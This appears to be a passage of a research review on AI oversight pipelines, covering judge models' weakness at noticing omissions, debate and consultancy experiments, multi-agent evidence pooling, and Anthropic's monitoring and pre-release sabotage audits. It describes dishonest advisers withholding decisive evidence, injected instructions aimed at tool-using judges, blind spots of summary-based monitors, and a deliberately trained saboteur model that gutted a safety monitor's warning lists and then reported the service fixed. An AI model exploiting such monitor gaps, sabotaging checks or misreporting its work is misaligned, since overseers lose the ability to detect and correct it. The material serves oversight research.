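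The survey gives no figures for the computation required, but notes that it compounds when later checks depend on earlier ones. As an invented example, suppose a judge reads a packet of 10,000 tokens (pieces of words), then makes eight checks that each add 2,000 tokens, rereading everything after each one. It processes 162,000 tokens before giving a verdict, about 16 times as many as a judge that reads the packet once. Reusing earlier computation can reduce this work, but the checks must still run in sequence, so the verdict takes longer.

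Tools also create new ways for the judge to go wrong. A web page or file that the judge opens may contain instructions meant to manipulate it. Rerunning an agent's script may change the files the judge wants to inspect. A database may also have changed since the agent finished, in which case a new query would return its current contents instead of its contents at that time.

Giving the judge tools mostly moves the division between gathering and judging inside one system. The judge still reaches its verdict from an internal packet, made up of the files it opened, the search results it received and any notes it kept. If it never opens page 212, it will be no better informed about that page than a judge whose gatherer left it out. Its search may even be more biased than a separate gatherer's if it has already begun to favour a verdict.

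This lets the judge go back to the source when something seems to be missing. How much this helps depends on whether the judge notices the gap and when it stops looking. According to the survey, existing systems stop when several judges agree, when the verdict stops changing or when the evidence seems sufficient, but none of these signals shows that the judge's confidence is justified.

Researchers could find the source of any benefit of giving a judge tools by testing the same model with a fixed packet of evidence, with tools, and with a fixed packet of everything the tool-using version had collected. If the last two did equally well, the benefit would come from better evidence, which a separate gatherer could also supply. If the version with tools still did better, choosing each check would itself be helping the judge.

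## Tests of whether AI judges notice what is missing

A judge can ask for a missing page only if it notices that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple form of this ability. The researchers gave language models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. An ordinary file-comparison program can do this perfectly, but the best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored only 71%. The score falls when a model misses a deleted line or lists a line that is still there.

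Insertions were much easier to find than deletions. On poems, three models scored about 99% for added lines but between 30% and 74% for deleted ones. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the added lines came from Harry Potter and would look out of place in a poem even without the original for comparison. The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern for oversight because the important omission may be a single page.

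When Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something, the three models' average scores rose from 67% to 83%, from 36% to 52% and from 40% to 62%. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which links each piece of text to other relevant pieces, has nothing to link to at a gap. But a marker also shows where the gap is, so it might help even if that explanation is wrong. Gatherers could mark their own cuts, for example with "pages 201 to 230 left out".

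In June 2026, the leaderboard on the project site for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still showed no newer models. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests newer models on a related task, using pictures with an essential part edited out. Nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, recognised that the part was not visible in 40% to 70% of 452 edited pictures, compared with 98% for people. The models were right about at least 94% of the unedited pictures. Newer models therefore still have trouble noticing what is missing, at least in images.

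### Removing one fact from a medical note

The models in AbsenceBench only had to match identical lines. Checking a summary against its source is harder, because the summary rewords the source and leaves some things out for good reason. *AI scribes*, for example, turn a recorded medical consultation into a note for the patient's file, and a judge model often compares the note with the transcript.

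In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges notice omissions. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and one of the judges they tested came from Composo's own product.

The researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. They could not use doctors' notes unaltered, because an audit of 98 found at least one significant discrepancy with the transcript in every one. So a model listed the facts in each transcript, and the team used the list to repair the doctor's note. They then removed a single fact from the repaired note, such as the patient's allergy to an antibiotic.

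Removing a fact from a medical note was difficult because the notes repeat information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed a check by other models, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The final test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact, and 112 clean notes for comparison.

The main measure is *paired discrimination*, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half. A judge that ranked 30 of 100 pairs correctly, ranked 10 incorrectly and tied the other 60 would score 0.60. Random guessing would average 0.50.

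Fox and colleagues tested one GPT model as a judge in eight designs. The designs varied whether the judge checked accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and whether it judged once or eight times. Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

In practice, a judge sees a single note and must decide whether to flag it without a clean version for comparison. The last two columns show how well four of the designs did this.

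| What the judge did | Added or altered facts, paired | Omissions, paired | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

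A judge that flagged notes at random would flag complete and incomplete notes at the same rate, and these judges did little better. Asking for a yes-or-no answer on whether a note was complete made the judge flag far more notes, but many of the extra notes it flagged were complete.

Judges have a similar weakness outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys and were six to seven times as likely to catch a wrongly added item as a missing one. This kind of review shortens the key without making it more complete, much as the second analysts in NRC's tests removed false alarms but did not increase the number of cracks found. However, Fox and colleagues cite a study of mental-health chatbots by Hussain and colleagues that suggests the opposite, although it used a different task and measure.

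### Rewording, voting and rewriting the prompt

The usual ways of improving a judge helped only slightly. Telling it to check completeness as well as accuracy raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.04 to 0.08. Asking it eight times and combining the answers added 0.01 to 0.05.

The instructions for Composo's own judge originally said that omissions were not errors, and the judge detected 16% of omissions. Deleting that statement lowered the detection rate to 13%. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions then raised it to 26%, but the judge still missed about three-quarters of them. The false-alarm rate was 12% for all three versions.

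The researchers also used GEPA, a program that tests a prompt on practice cases, rewrites it based on what went wrong, and keeps the rewrites that score better. The best prompt it produced for an ordinary judge raised paired discrimination by only 0.004 on consultations outside the practice set.

An earlier search with the same program had produced a more useful prompt, which told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The prompt did not help at first because the researchers limited the judge to a short answer with no reasoning beforehand.

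### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues argue that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look up. "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" does, so they built a pipeline that asks many questions of the second kind. Suppose a patient mentions an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the scribe leaves it out. The pipeline works as follows:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists about 39 facts. One is that the patient is allergic to clindamycin.
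2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the others by importance. It grades the allergy as critical, because a doctor who didn't know about it might prescribe the drug.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent. It marks the allergy as absent, and another model looks again to make sure.
4. The pipeline flags the note because a critical fact is absent, and names the fact.

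This method detected 24.6% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Among critical omissions, it detected 39.7%.

The last step affects how many omissions the judge detects. A more common approach is to calculate the share of facts that a note contains and flag notes with a low share. But one missing fact out of 38 barely changes the share, which averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. On a smaller set of notes, this approach detected 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6% from the same verdicts and with the same false-alarm rate. Reducing the verdicts to a share loses information inside the judge, because the share doesn't show which fact is missing.

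The second version uses GEPA's earlier prompt in a single call, lets the model reason, and flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. It detected 36.9% of omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, and cost about 5 cents a note instead of 45. But it gives only a score, so a doctor would have to reread the whole note to find the problem. The pipeline is poor at detecting invented facts, because an invention does not remove anything from the list, so it would have to run alongside an ordinary judge.

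The test may favour the pipeline because both begin by listing facts from the transcript, and the same model makes both lists. However, a cruder fact-by-fact method that used different prompts and a different model to list the facts ranked the omission pairs about as well, though its own rule flagged nearly every clean note. In a sample of ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, a physician sided with the pipeline every time. The physician did not know which judge had given which verdict, but was one of the authors.

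### Reasoning and the choice of model

The gain could come from extra computation rather than the fact-by-fact method. To test this, the team ran the same GPT model on the same 131 omission pairs and either gave it a list of facts, let it reason, or did both.

| Judge | Omissions, paired |
|---|---|
| One score for the note | 0.57 |
| One score, with the fact list | 0.63 |
| One score, with reasoning | 0.67 |
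| One score, with the fact list and reasoning | 0.70 |
| A separate verdict on each fact, no reasoning | 0.79 |

Reasoning helped the plain judge considerably, but separate verdicts helped more than the list and reasoning together. Some rows come from a single run, so small differences between rows mean little.

The choice of model also matters. A plain judge that gave one score for accuracy and completeness detected 4.7% of omissions with the GPT model, at a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same prompt detected 19.9%, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. On the smaller set of notes, the pipeline did modestly better than Gemini's plain judge, detecting 22.1% of omissions against 16.5% at equal false-alarm rates. Gemini can't run with reasoning switched off, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its improvement over GPT came from the model itself.

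The failure of ordinary judges to tell incomplete notes from complete ones is therefore partly specific to one model run without reasoning. The gap between detecting additions and detecting omissions is more general. Gemini's paired discrimination was 0.96 for added or altered facts and 0.68 for omissions. Reasoning improved the GPT model's detection of both, but it improved detection of additions more, which widened the gap.

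### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

In 57 of the 293 omissions, the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left another mention of it elsewhere in the note. For example, clindamycin might be missing from the allergy list while the treatment plan still mentions that the doctor avoided it because of an allergy. The pipeline flagged none of these notes. The single prompt flagged four, or 7%, which is about the rate at which it wrongly flagged clean notes.

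It is debatable whether the judges were wrong to pass these notes, since a careful reader could still find the fact. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built. A doctor who checked only the allergy list would miss it. They suggest checking each section of the note separately, but have not tested this.

### Why the remedy needs the source

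Fact-by-fact checking works only if somebody has the source. A judge that has only the note cannot learn that the patient mentioned an allergy if the note omits it. Similarly, a judge with ten excerpts from a 500-page transcript could check every fact in them and still miss the deleted tests on page 212 because no excerpt includes that page.

In factored oversight, before the packet reaches the judge, another model could list the important facts in the full transcript and check whether the packet includes them. This gives up some of the savings from dividing the work, because the checker has to read all 500 pages. Selection loss can also occur at this step, because the checker can't look for a fact it didn't list. In the medical test, the model recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for scripted consultations, but this count excludes three of the 30 consultations because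 their lists failed a quality check. An agent's transcript may be far longer than a consultation, and its important facts may be harder to predict.

The checker would also need to know which omissions matter, because a packet leaves out most of the source on purpose. When Fox and colleagues let the pipeline flag notes that lacked moderately important facts, detection rose to 59%, but the pipeline also flagged 36% of the clean notes.

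### Notes from three commercial scribes

Most real omissions are less clear-cut than planted ones, so Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from the same 142 consultations, all acted or scripted. AI models proposed possible errors, then two models tried to refute each of the more important ones, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this check in 177 notes (31.3%). The rate falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded, some of which a scribe with access to the patient's file might have avoided.

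Some of the errors could affect care. One note listed half the maximum dose of paracetamol the doctor had specified, and two of the scribes recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. On a sample of the notes, changing only the instruction to one reviewing model raised the share of proposed errors it accepted from 9% to 79%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes counted as containing an error, depending on the standard. Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked 33 accepted errors between them and upheld 32. They also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, so either the models were too strict or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged.

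Omissions made up 23% of the errors the AI reviewers accepted, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in several human audits. The AI reviewers' difficulty recognizing what is missing may explain part of this gap. They accepted 6% of the proposed omissions and 25% of the proposed fabrications, although it is also easier to argue that an omission doesn't matter.

The team then ran three judges on 87 of these notes in which the reviewers had accepted an omission and 174 in which they had accepted no error. Each judge kept its original threshold.

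| Judge | Planted omissions detected | False alarms | Real omission notes flagged | Flags on notes with no accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

All three flagged more notes, partly because real notes leave out more than one fact. The last column probably overstates the false-alarm rates, since notes that passed a strict review may still have omissions. Even so, a threshold that works on planted omissions doesn't work on real notes. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the omission notes and 5.2% of the others, but the researchers chose that threshold using the same notes, so it may do worse on new ones.

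The pipeline's explanations were more reliable than its threshold for flagging notes. It flagged 45 of the 87 omission notes, and in 34 of those 45 it named an omission that the reviewers had also found, according to a rough comparison of the wording.

### Whether people miss omissions too

There is only thin evidence for Fox and colleagues' suggestion that people don't share the AI judges' particular weakness with omissions. It comes from Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which had planted errors or omissions. The doctors caught errors and omissions about equally often, roughly a quarter to a third of the time. An epocrates summary reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the faults. With only four faulty drafts, the study can't rule out a moderate difference between errors and omissions.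 The doctors' overall detection rate was also no better than the best AI judges' rate on planted omissions.

The doctors had no source document to compare against, so they presumably noticed omissions because they knew what a safe reply should contain. An AI judge with only a packet could use background knowledge in the same way. For example, it might notice that a report on a software repair never mentions tests, but it could not tell that the agent had deleted three of them.

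Having the source helps people notice omissions, but they still miss many. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which clinicians with the source document found about half of the omissions. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI scribes, says omissions may be particularly hard for people to identify because they have to recognise what is absent. Ought's judges often had the same difficulty.

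## Experiments in which other agents gather the evidence

A judge that can't tell what evidence is missing has to rely on the gatherer to include it. In experiments, a lone adviser with a fixed answer to defend often kept the decisive evidence from the judge. Agents with no such motive often failed to mention it too, though some simple rules for sharing recovered most of what they had left out.

### Advisers who argue for an answer

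The best-known experiments on gatherers with a stake in the outcome date from 2023 and 2024 and used AI models far weaker than current ones. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. In consultancy, one adviser who could read the story argued for one of the answers, which was wrong half the time. In debate, two advisers argued for opposite answers. The advisers could write whatever they liked, but the software highlighted exact quotations from the story, so the judge knew which words were genuine. The same 19 people served as advisers and judges, so the advisers knew more about the story than the judges did but were no more capable.

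Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with AI advisers and both human and AI judges. The table's last column shows how well readers do with the whole story, though its figures for human judges are estimates.

| Advisers and judge | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposing advisers | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
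| Human advisers, human judge (2023) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| AI advisers, human judge (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| AI advisers, AI judge (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

An opponent raised accuracy by 10 percentage points for human judges and by 22 for AI judges. The AI judge still did much worse than a model that could read the story.

When a human adviser argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues reviewed the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 52% of them, or about 13 of 25, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Judges could keep asking questions for a small deduction from their score, but they had to work out what to ask for. In a debate, the opponent could quote the passage that the first adviser had left out.

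Judges made more mistakes with lone advisers than in debates, even though lone advisers revealed more of the story (5.8% of the text on average, compared with 3.5%). In 46% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the adviser with the right answer had not presented important evidence, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after one round. The 2023 comparison was imperfect because the sessions with lone advisers began about four months after the debates, and the group of advisers changed over that time.

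Adding an opponent helps less if the lone adviser argues unconvincingly for wrong answers. When GPT-4 gave the advice in the 2023 experiment, human judges scored 80% with one adviser and 78% with two. With a lone GPT-4 adviser, they scored higher when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), probably because its false arguments were easy to recognize.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether human judges benefited from questioning the debaters. Judges who did so were no more accurate than judges who read a finished debate. Questions from the judge may add little when an opposing debater is already looking for gaps in the argument.

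### When the adviser is usually right

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a severe test for a judge, because in ordinary use a model argues for the answer it would have given anyway, which may be right nine times out of ten. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), some advisers chose which answer to defend. Weak AI judges did slightly better with a lone adviser than with a debate when the adviser chose correctly, but much worse when it chose wrongly. The value of an opponent therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. As a made-up example, if an opponent lowered accuracy by 2 points when the adviser was right and raised it by 20 when the adviser was wrong, including one would raise average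 accuracy once the adviser was wrong more than about 9% of the time.

More recent experiments have produced mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had opinions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence more than debate did.

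Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was right most of the time but not always. The 192 participants in the first study answered questions about law, medicine and an invented language. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they were right more often when the model was wrong. That comparison was not among the planned tests, so it needs repeating.

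In the second study, 106 people saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. They were right 74% of the time, or 73% if the model had also suggested what to look up. Accepting all the model's answers would again have scored 75%. After the research, they were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. These judges could gather their own evidence, but they had already seen the model's answer and may have looked mainly for support for it. An overseer who wants an independent check should probably withhold the gatherer's conclusion until the judge has searched the source.

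### Advisers who can change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, studied advisers who were more capable than the judge, not just better informed. The judge, a small model, could read the whole question, but the questions were at graduate level or harder. The team kept only questions on which two stronger models disagreed and one was right. In their method, the two advisers identify the point their disagreement depends on, examine it, and may switch sides. The judge then reads the discussion and decides.

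| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which advisers could switch sides | 62.1% |

Debate did worse here than collecting two opinions. In the story experiments, an opponent could expose an omission by quoting the text, but here the judge had to follow technical reasoning, and it may have found two persuasive arguments harder to assess than two plain ones.

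The gain from discussion came almost entirely from the advisers. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge whose decisions the team tracked accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. This judge therefore offered almost no protection against what Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", in which both advisers settle on the wrong answer. Always siding with the better of the two advisers would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the new method, but an overseer would need to know in advance which adviser was better.

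With one pair of advisers, the method beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did worse for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth. Two dishonest advisers could agree on a false answer, and the judge would probably accept it.

### Evidence divided among several agents

Agents can lose evidence even when none of them has a stake in the verdict. Suppose two gatherers each read half of a 500-page transcript of another agent's work. One sees the agent delete three tests, and the other sees it report that every test passed. Each may think its fact isn't worth mentioning, because the dishonesty is apparent only when the two facts are combined.

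Psychologists call this kind of problem a *hidden profile*. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned it into a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that the western city lies across a bridge, the eastern town lies through a tunnel, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the northern hill, so the hill looks like the worst choice. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold facts about a supply truck that was heading for the tunnel and a fire that is blocking it. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the hill, which people can still reach by road.

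Li and colleagues first tested three tasks on people and on groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The agents were equally capable and differed only in what they knew. Nobody told them that their information differed, and they voted after talking, so each was both a gatherer and a judge.

| | All facts given to everyone | Facts divided, before discussion | Facts divided, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 12.5% | 38.5% |
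| GPT-4.1 | 73.3% | 0.8% | 23.3% |

Discussion recovered about 54% of the accuracy lost when the facts were split among a group of people, and 31% for groups of GPT-4.1 agents. On all 65 tasks, 15 models averaged 80.7% accuracy when one agent had every fact and 30.1% when a group had to pool them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, compared with 98.1% when it had all the facts.

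These figures describe an unusually bad case. The shared facts point to a wrong answer by design, and the team chose most of the tasks by keeping only those that GPT-4.1 usually failed without pooled facts and usually solved with all the facts. When gatherers divide a real transcript, the parts they share will often point to the right answer. The benchmark is better evidence of how agents lose facts than of how often they would in practice.

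Larger groups also did worse. Discussion added 35 points with three agents but less than one point with seven, although the results for seven agents come from only five tasks.

### Making agents disclose what they know

Li and colleagues changed the discussion rules on 18 tasks to find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them.

| Rule | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
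| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises what the others have said each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of sharing facts and doubts before the vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Everyone's information added to their first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once every fact was shared, the agents nearly always reached the right answer, so the main problem was selection loss. In the third arrangement, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading answer might be wrong. For GPT-4.1, this worked almost as well as full disclosure, even though nobody told the agents that their facts differed.

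The gains might be smaller elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55% on the full benchmark after ordinary discussion, so its 17.3% here suggests that these 18 tasks were unusually hard or that the set-up differed.

Telling agents to share all their information was less effective. GPT-4.1 agents given that instruction scored 46.7% on the three original tasks. Software that attaches the facts automatically doesn't depend on an agent's judgment about what to share. This is practical in HiddenBench because each agent has only a short list of facts, but a gatherer with 250 pages can't attach them all without defeating the purpose of dividing the work.

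Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, control the conversation instead. After each message, their system asks every agent how likely it thinks each answer is. It then checks for problems such as repetition, or agreement that forms before much evidence has appeared. It may ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact, and it chooses who speaks next. It sends requests for evidence to the agent that has spoken least, which is the most likely to have evidence left to share. The system never sees the private facts itself.

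On HiddenBench, the best version averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents took turns in a fixed order. It also beat the 70% that the models averaged when each agent had all the facts but could not discuss them. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because discussion can correct reasoning errors as well as reveal facts. The decimals in the results suggest that the team scored its method on 45 cases and the other conditions on all 65 tasks, so the exact gap is uncertain. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it tries out the possible next steps before committing to one.

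Removing the step that brings in quiet agents reduced accuracy most, and removing requests for new evidence also reduced it. An overseer could use this idea without the rest of the system by asking each gatherer, before the judge decides, for one relevant fact that nobody has mentioned.

### Searchers that serve one coordinator

Many AI research products use cooperative gatherers. Several agents search the web and one model decides what to do with their findings. In Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, the gatherers are called Searchers and the decider is the Navigator. Both are versions of the same small model with different training, so neither is clearly stronger. A question goes through three stages:

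1. One or more Searchers look for evidence and return a record of what they did.
2. The Navigator turns the records into a graph that links each claim to the evidence for and against it. It looks for unsupported claims, contradictions and unanswered parts of the question, and sends out new Searchers to deal with them.
3. The Navigator clears its working notes and answers from the question and the graph alone.

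The team tested the system on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. They also replaced the Searchers with other models while keeping the Navigator the same.

| Searcher | One search | Eight searches, majority vote | Argus, starting with eight searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 55.0% | 56.2% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 64.0% | 60.0% | 78.5% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 70.2% | 67.0% | 82.4% |

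Voting over eight independent searches did little better than one search, and sometimes worse, perhaps because the Searchers tended to miss the same things. Argus did much better, but some of the gain comes from doing more work, since it could send out further searches after the first eight. It also uses those further searches to address follow-up loss. Even when Argus began with a single search, it scored 62.2% with the small model, more than the vote over eight.

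The form of the packet also affected the Navigator's score. With the same searches, it scored 74.5% when the graph marked which evidence supported or contradicted each claim, 72.0% when the graph showed only the links, and 69.3% when it received the evidence and claims as plain text. A gatherer could therefore help a judge by stating which claims each excerpt supports or contradicts, provided it does so honestly.

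In its largest test, Argus began with 64 Searchers and reduced 25.6 million tokens of their output to 21,500, a ratio of about 1,200 to 1. It answered 86.2% of the questions correctly. Decisions can therefore be accurate despite severe compression when everyone knows the question from the start, which is not the case in a search for unspecified misconduct.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which the gatherers are weaker than the decider. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 gave tasks to *subagents* running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. On an internal research test, the team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Much of this gain may come from reading more. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents use about four times as many. On the BrowseComp benchmark, token use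 alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

The account also describes some of the gatherers' mistakes. When the lead agent gave short instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Early versions chose web pages designed to rank highly in search results over more authoritative sources. Human testers noticed this, which is the kind of problem automated tests can miss.

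### Retelling and filtering

Each time an agent summarises another agent's summary, more detail can disappear. If each summary had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail (an invented figure), the detail would survive five summaries about 59% of the time. A later agent can't restore a lost detail without going back to the source.

Anthropic compares the loss of information between subagents and a coordinator to the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it along a line. It recommends that subagents save their work as files and send the coordinator a short reference instead of retelling everything. The coordinator or a later judge can then open the original, but this prevents the loss only if one of them does.

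Summaries can help when they add to the record instead of replacing it. In HiddenBench, an agent that repeatedly summarised the discussion raised the accuracy of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, though Gemini's rose much more. Li and colleagues measured the final answers, not whether the summaries had distorted any facts. AI judges also sometimes do better on long agent records when another model first extracts the relevant parts, according to *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026).

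### Stronger gatherers and stronger judges

A more capable gatherer can help or harm the judge, depending on its aims. Khan and colleagues varied the strength of both the AI advisers and the judges. They made advisers more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model expected the judge to find most convincing. In debates, this made verdicts more accurate because it helped the adviser arguing for the right answer more than its opponent. With a lone adviser, it helped more when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, and accuracy fell. Stronger judges were more accurate at every level of debating skill.

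In Argus, where the gatherers are cooperative, replacing the small Searcher with Seed-2.0-Pro improved single searches by 15.2 points but the whole system by only 7.9. The Navigator had probably already been making up for some of the weaker Searcher's omissions by sending it back for more evidence. The Navigator also improved on what Seed-2.0-Pro could do alone, so a judge can help even when its gatherer is the stronger model.

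People can improve on a model's answers if they know things the model doesn't. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that people often answered the questions they knew the answers to and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That advantage will shrink as models learn more, and it would not help a judge recognise a bad answer on an unfamiliar subject.

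Neither Argus nor Anthropic's research system shows whether an overseer with a fixed budget should spend it on the gatherer or the judge. Argus kept the same Navigator throughout, and Anthropic compared its mixed team only with a single agent. A direct test would give the same agent records to weak and strong gatherers, pair each gatherer with weak and strong judges, and hold the total number of tokens constant.

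## Oversight pipelines in use: summaries, automated audits and outside reviewers

AI developers already separate gathering evidence from judging it when they monitor for misuse, test new models and answer to outside reviewers. The makers of the medical scribes and research agents described earlier do the same. Most of what is publicly known about these pipelines comes from the developers, who explain the steps but give few error rates. A controlled test that Anthropic ran on its own auditing is therefore unusually informative.

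### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Some misuse of it shows up only across many requests. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. In 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic looks for such patterns:

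1. A model summarises each interaction. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred, covering what the user wanted and any real-world results.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the types of use and possible harms. The report cites representative interactions.
3. The model also assigns a level of harm, using definitions and examples from the safeguards team. The team uses these levels to choose which reports people should review.
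4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The team can then warn or ban the user.

The instructions also tell the model to flag obvious harm that the definitions don't cover, which is how it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Excluding known testers, the worst misuse the team found was a small amount of advertising spam, though this covers only what the pipeline caught.

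Members of the team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough, allowing for minor faults. This is encouraging, but harmful interactions are probably rare, so an average over all interactions is a weak measure of how well those are summarized. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 summaries, 10 of them about harmful use, a 98% rate would allow 20 inadequate summaries, which could include all 10.

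The raters also judged each summary against a single interaction. The same advertisement appearing in hundreds of requests may reveal a click farm. A summary could omit the advertisement and still seem complete to a rater, but the next model could not then detect the pattern.

The reports on whole users are harder to check because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues say that these reports were highly reliable in practice and that they compared the harm levels with reviewers' verdicts, but they give no figures. The review procedure is also better at exposing false alarms than missed harm. If a report makes a harmful user look harmless, the reviewer has no reason to follow its citations to the interactions. Reading the full records of randomly chosen users would give an estimate of how many harmful users are missed. Sumers and colleagues note that having people read unflagged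 traffic raises privacy concerns, so planted cases may be a more practical test.

### Automated audits before release

In Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for testing a model's behaviour, people write short descriptions of situations to explore. An auditor model turns each one into a conversation with the target model, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the target calls. A judge model then scores the transcript for several kinds of bad behaviour, and people read the overall results and a selection of transcripts. The auditor model creates evidence as well as gathering it. The judge model judges single transcripts, but it also gathers evidence for the people who decide about the target as a whole.

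Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's version of this process on five models. They had trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. Petri, run with the same settings as for a real release, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 descriptions. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

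He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one incriminating transcript, the user asked a model to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs for deception and self-preservation, then reported that it had fixed the service.

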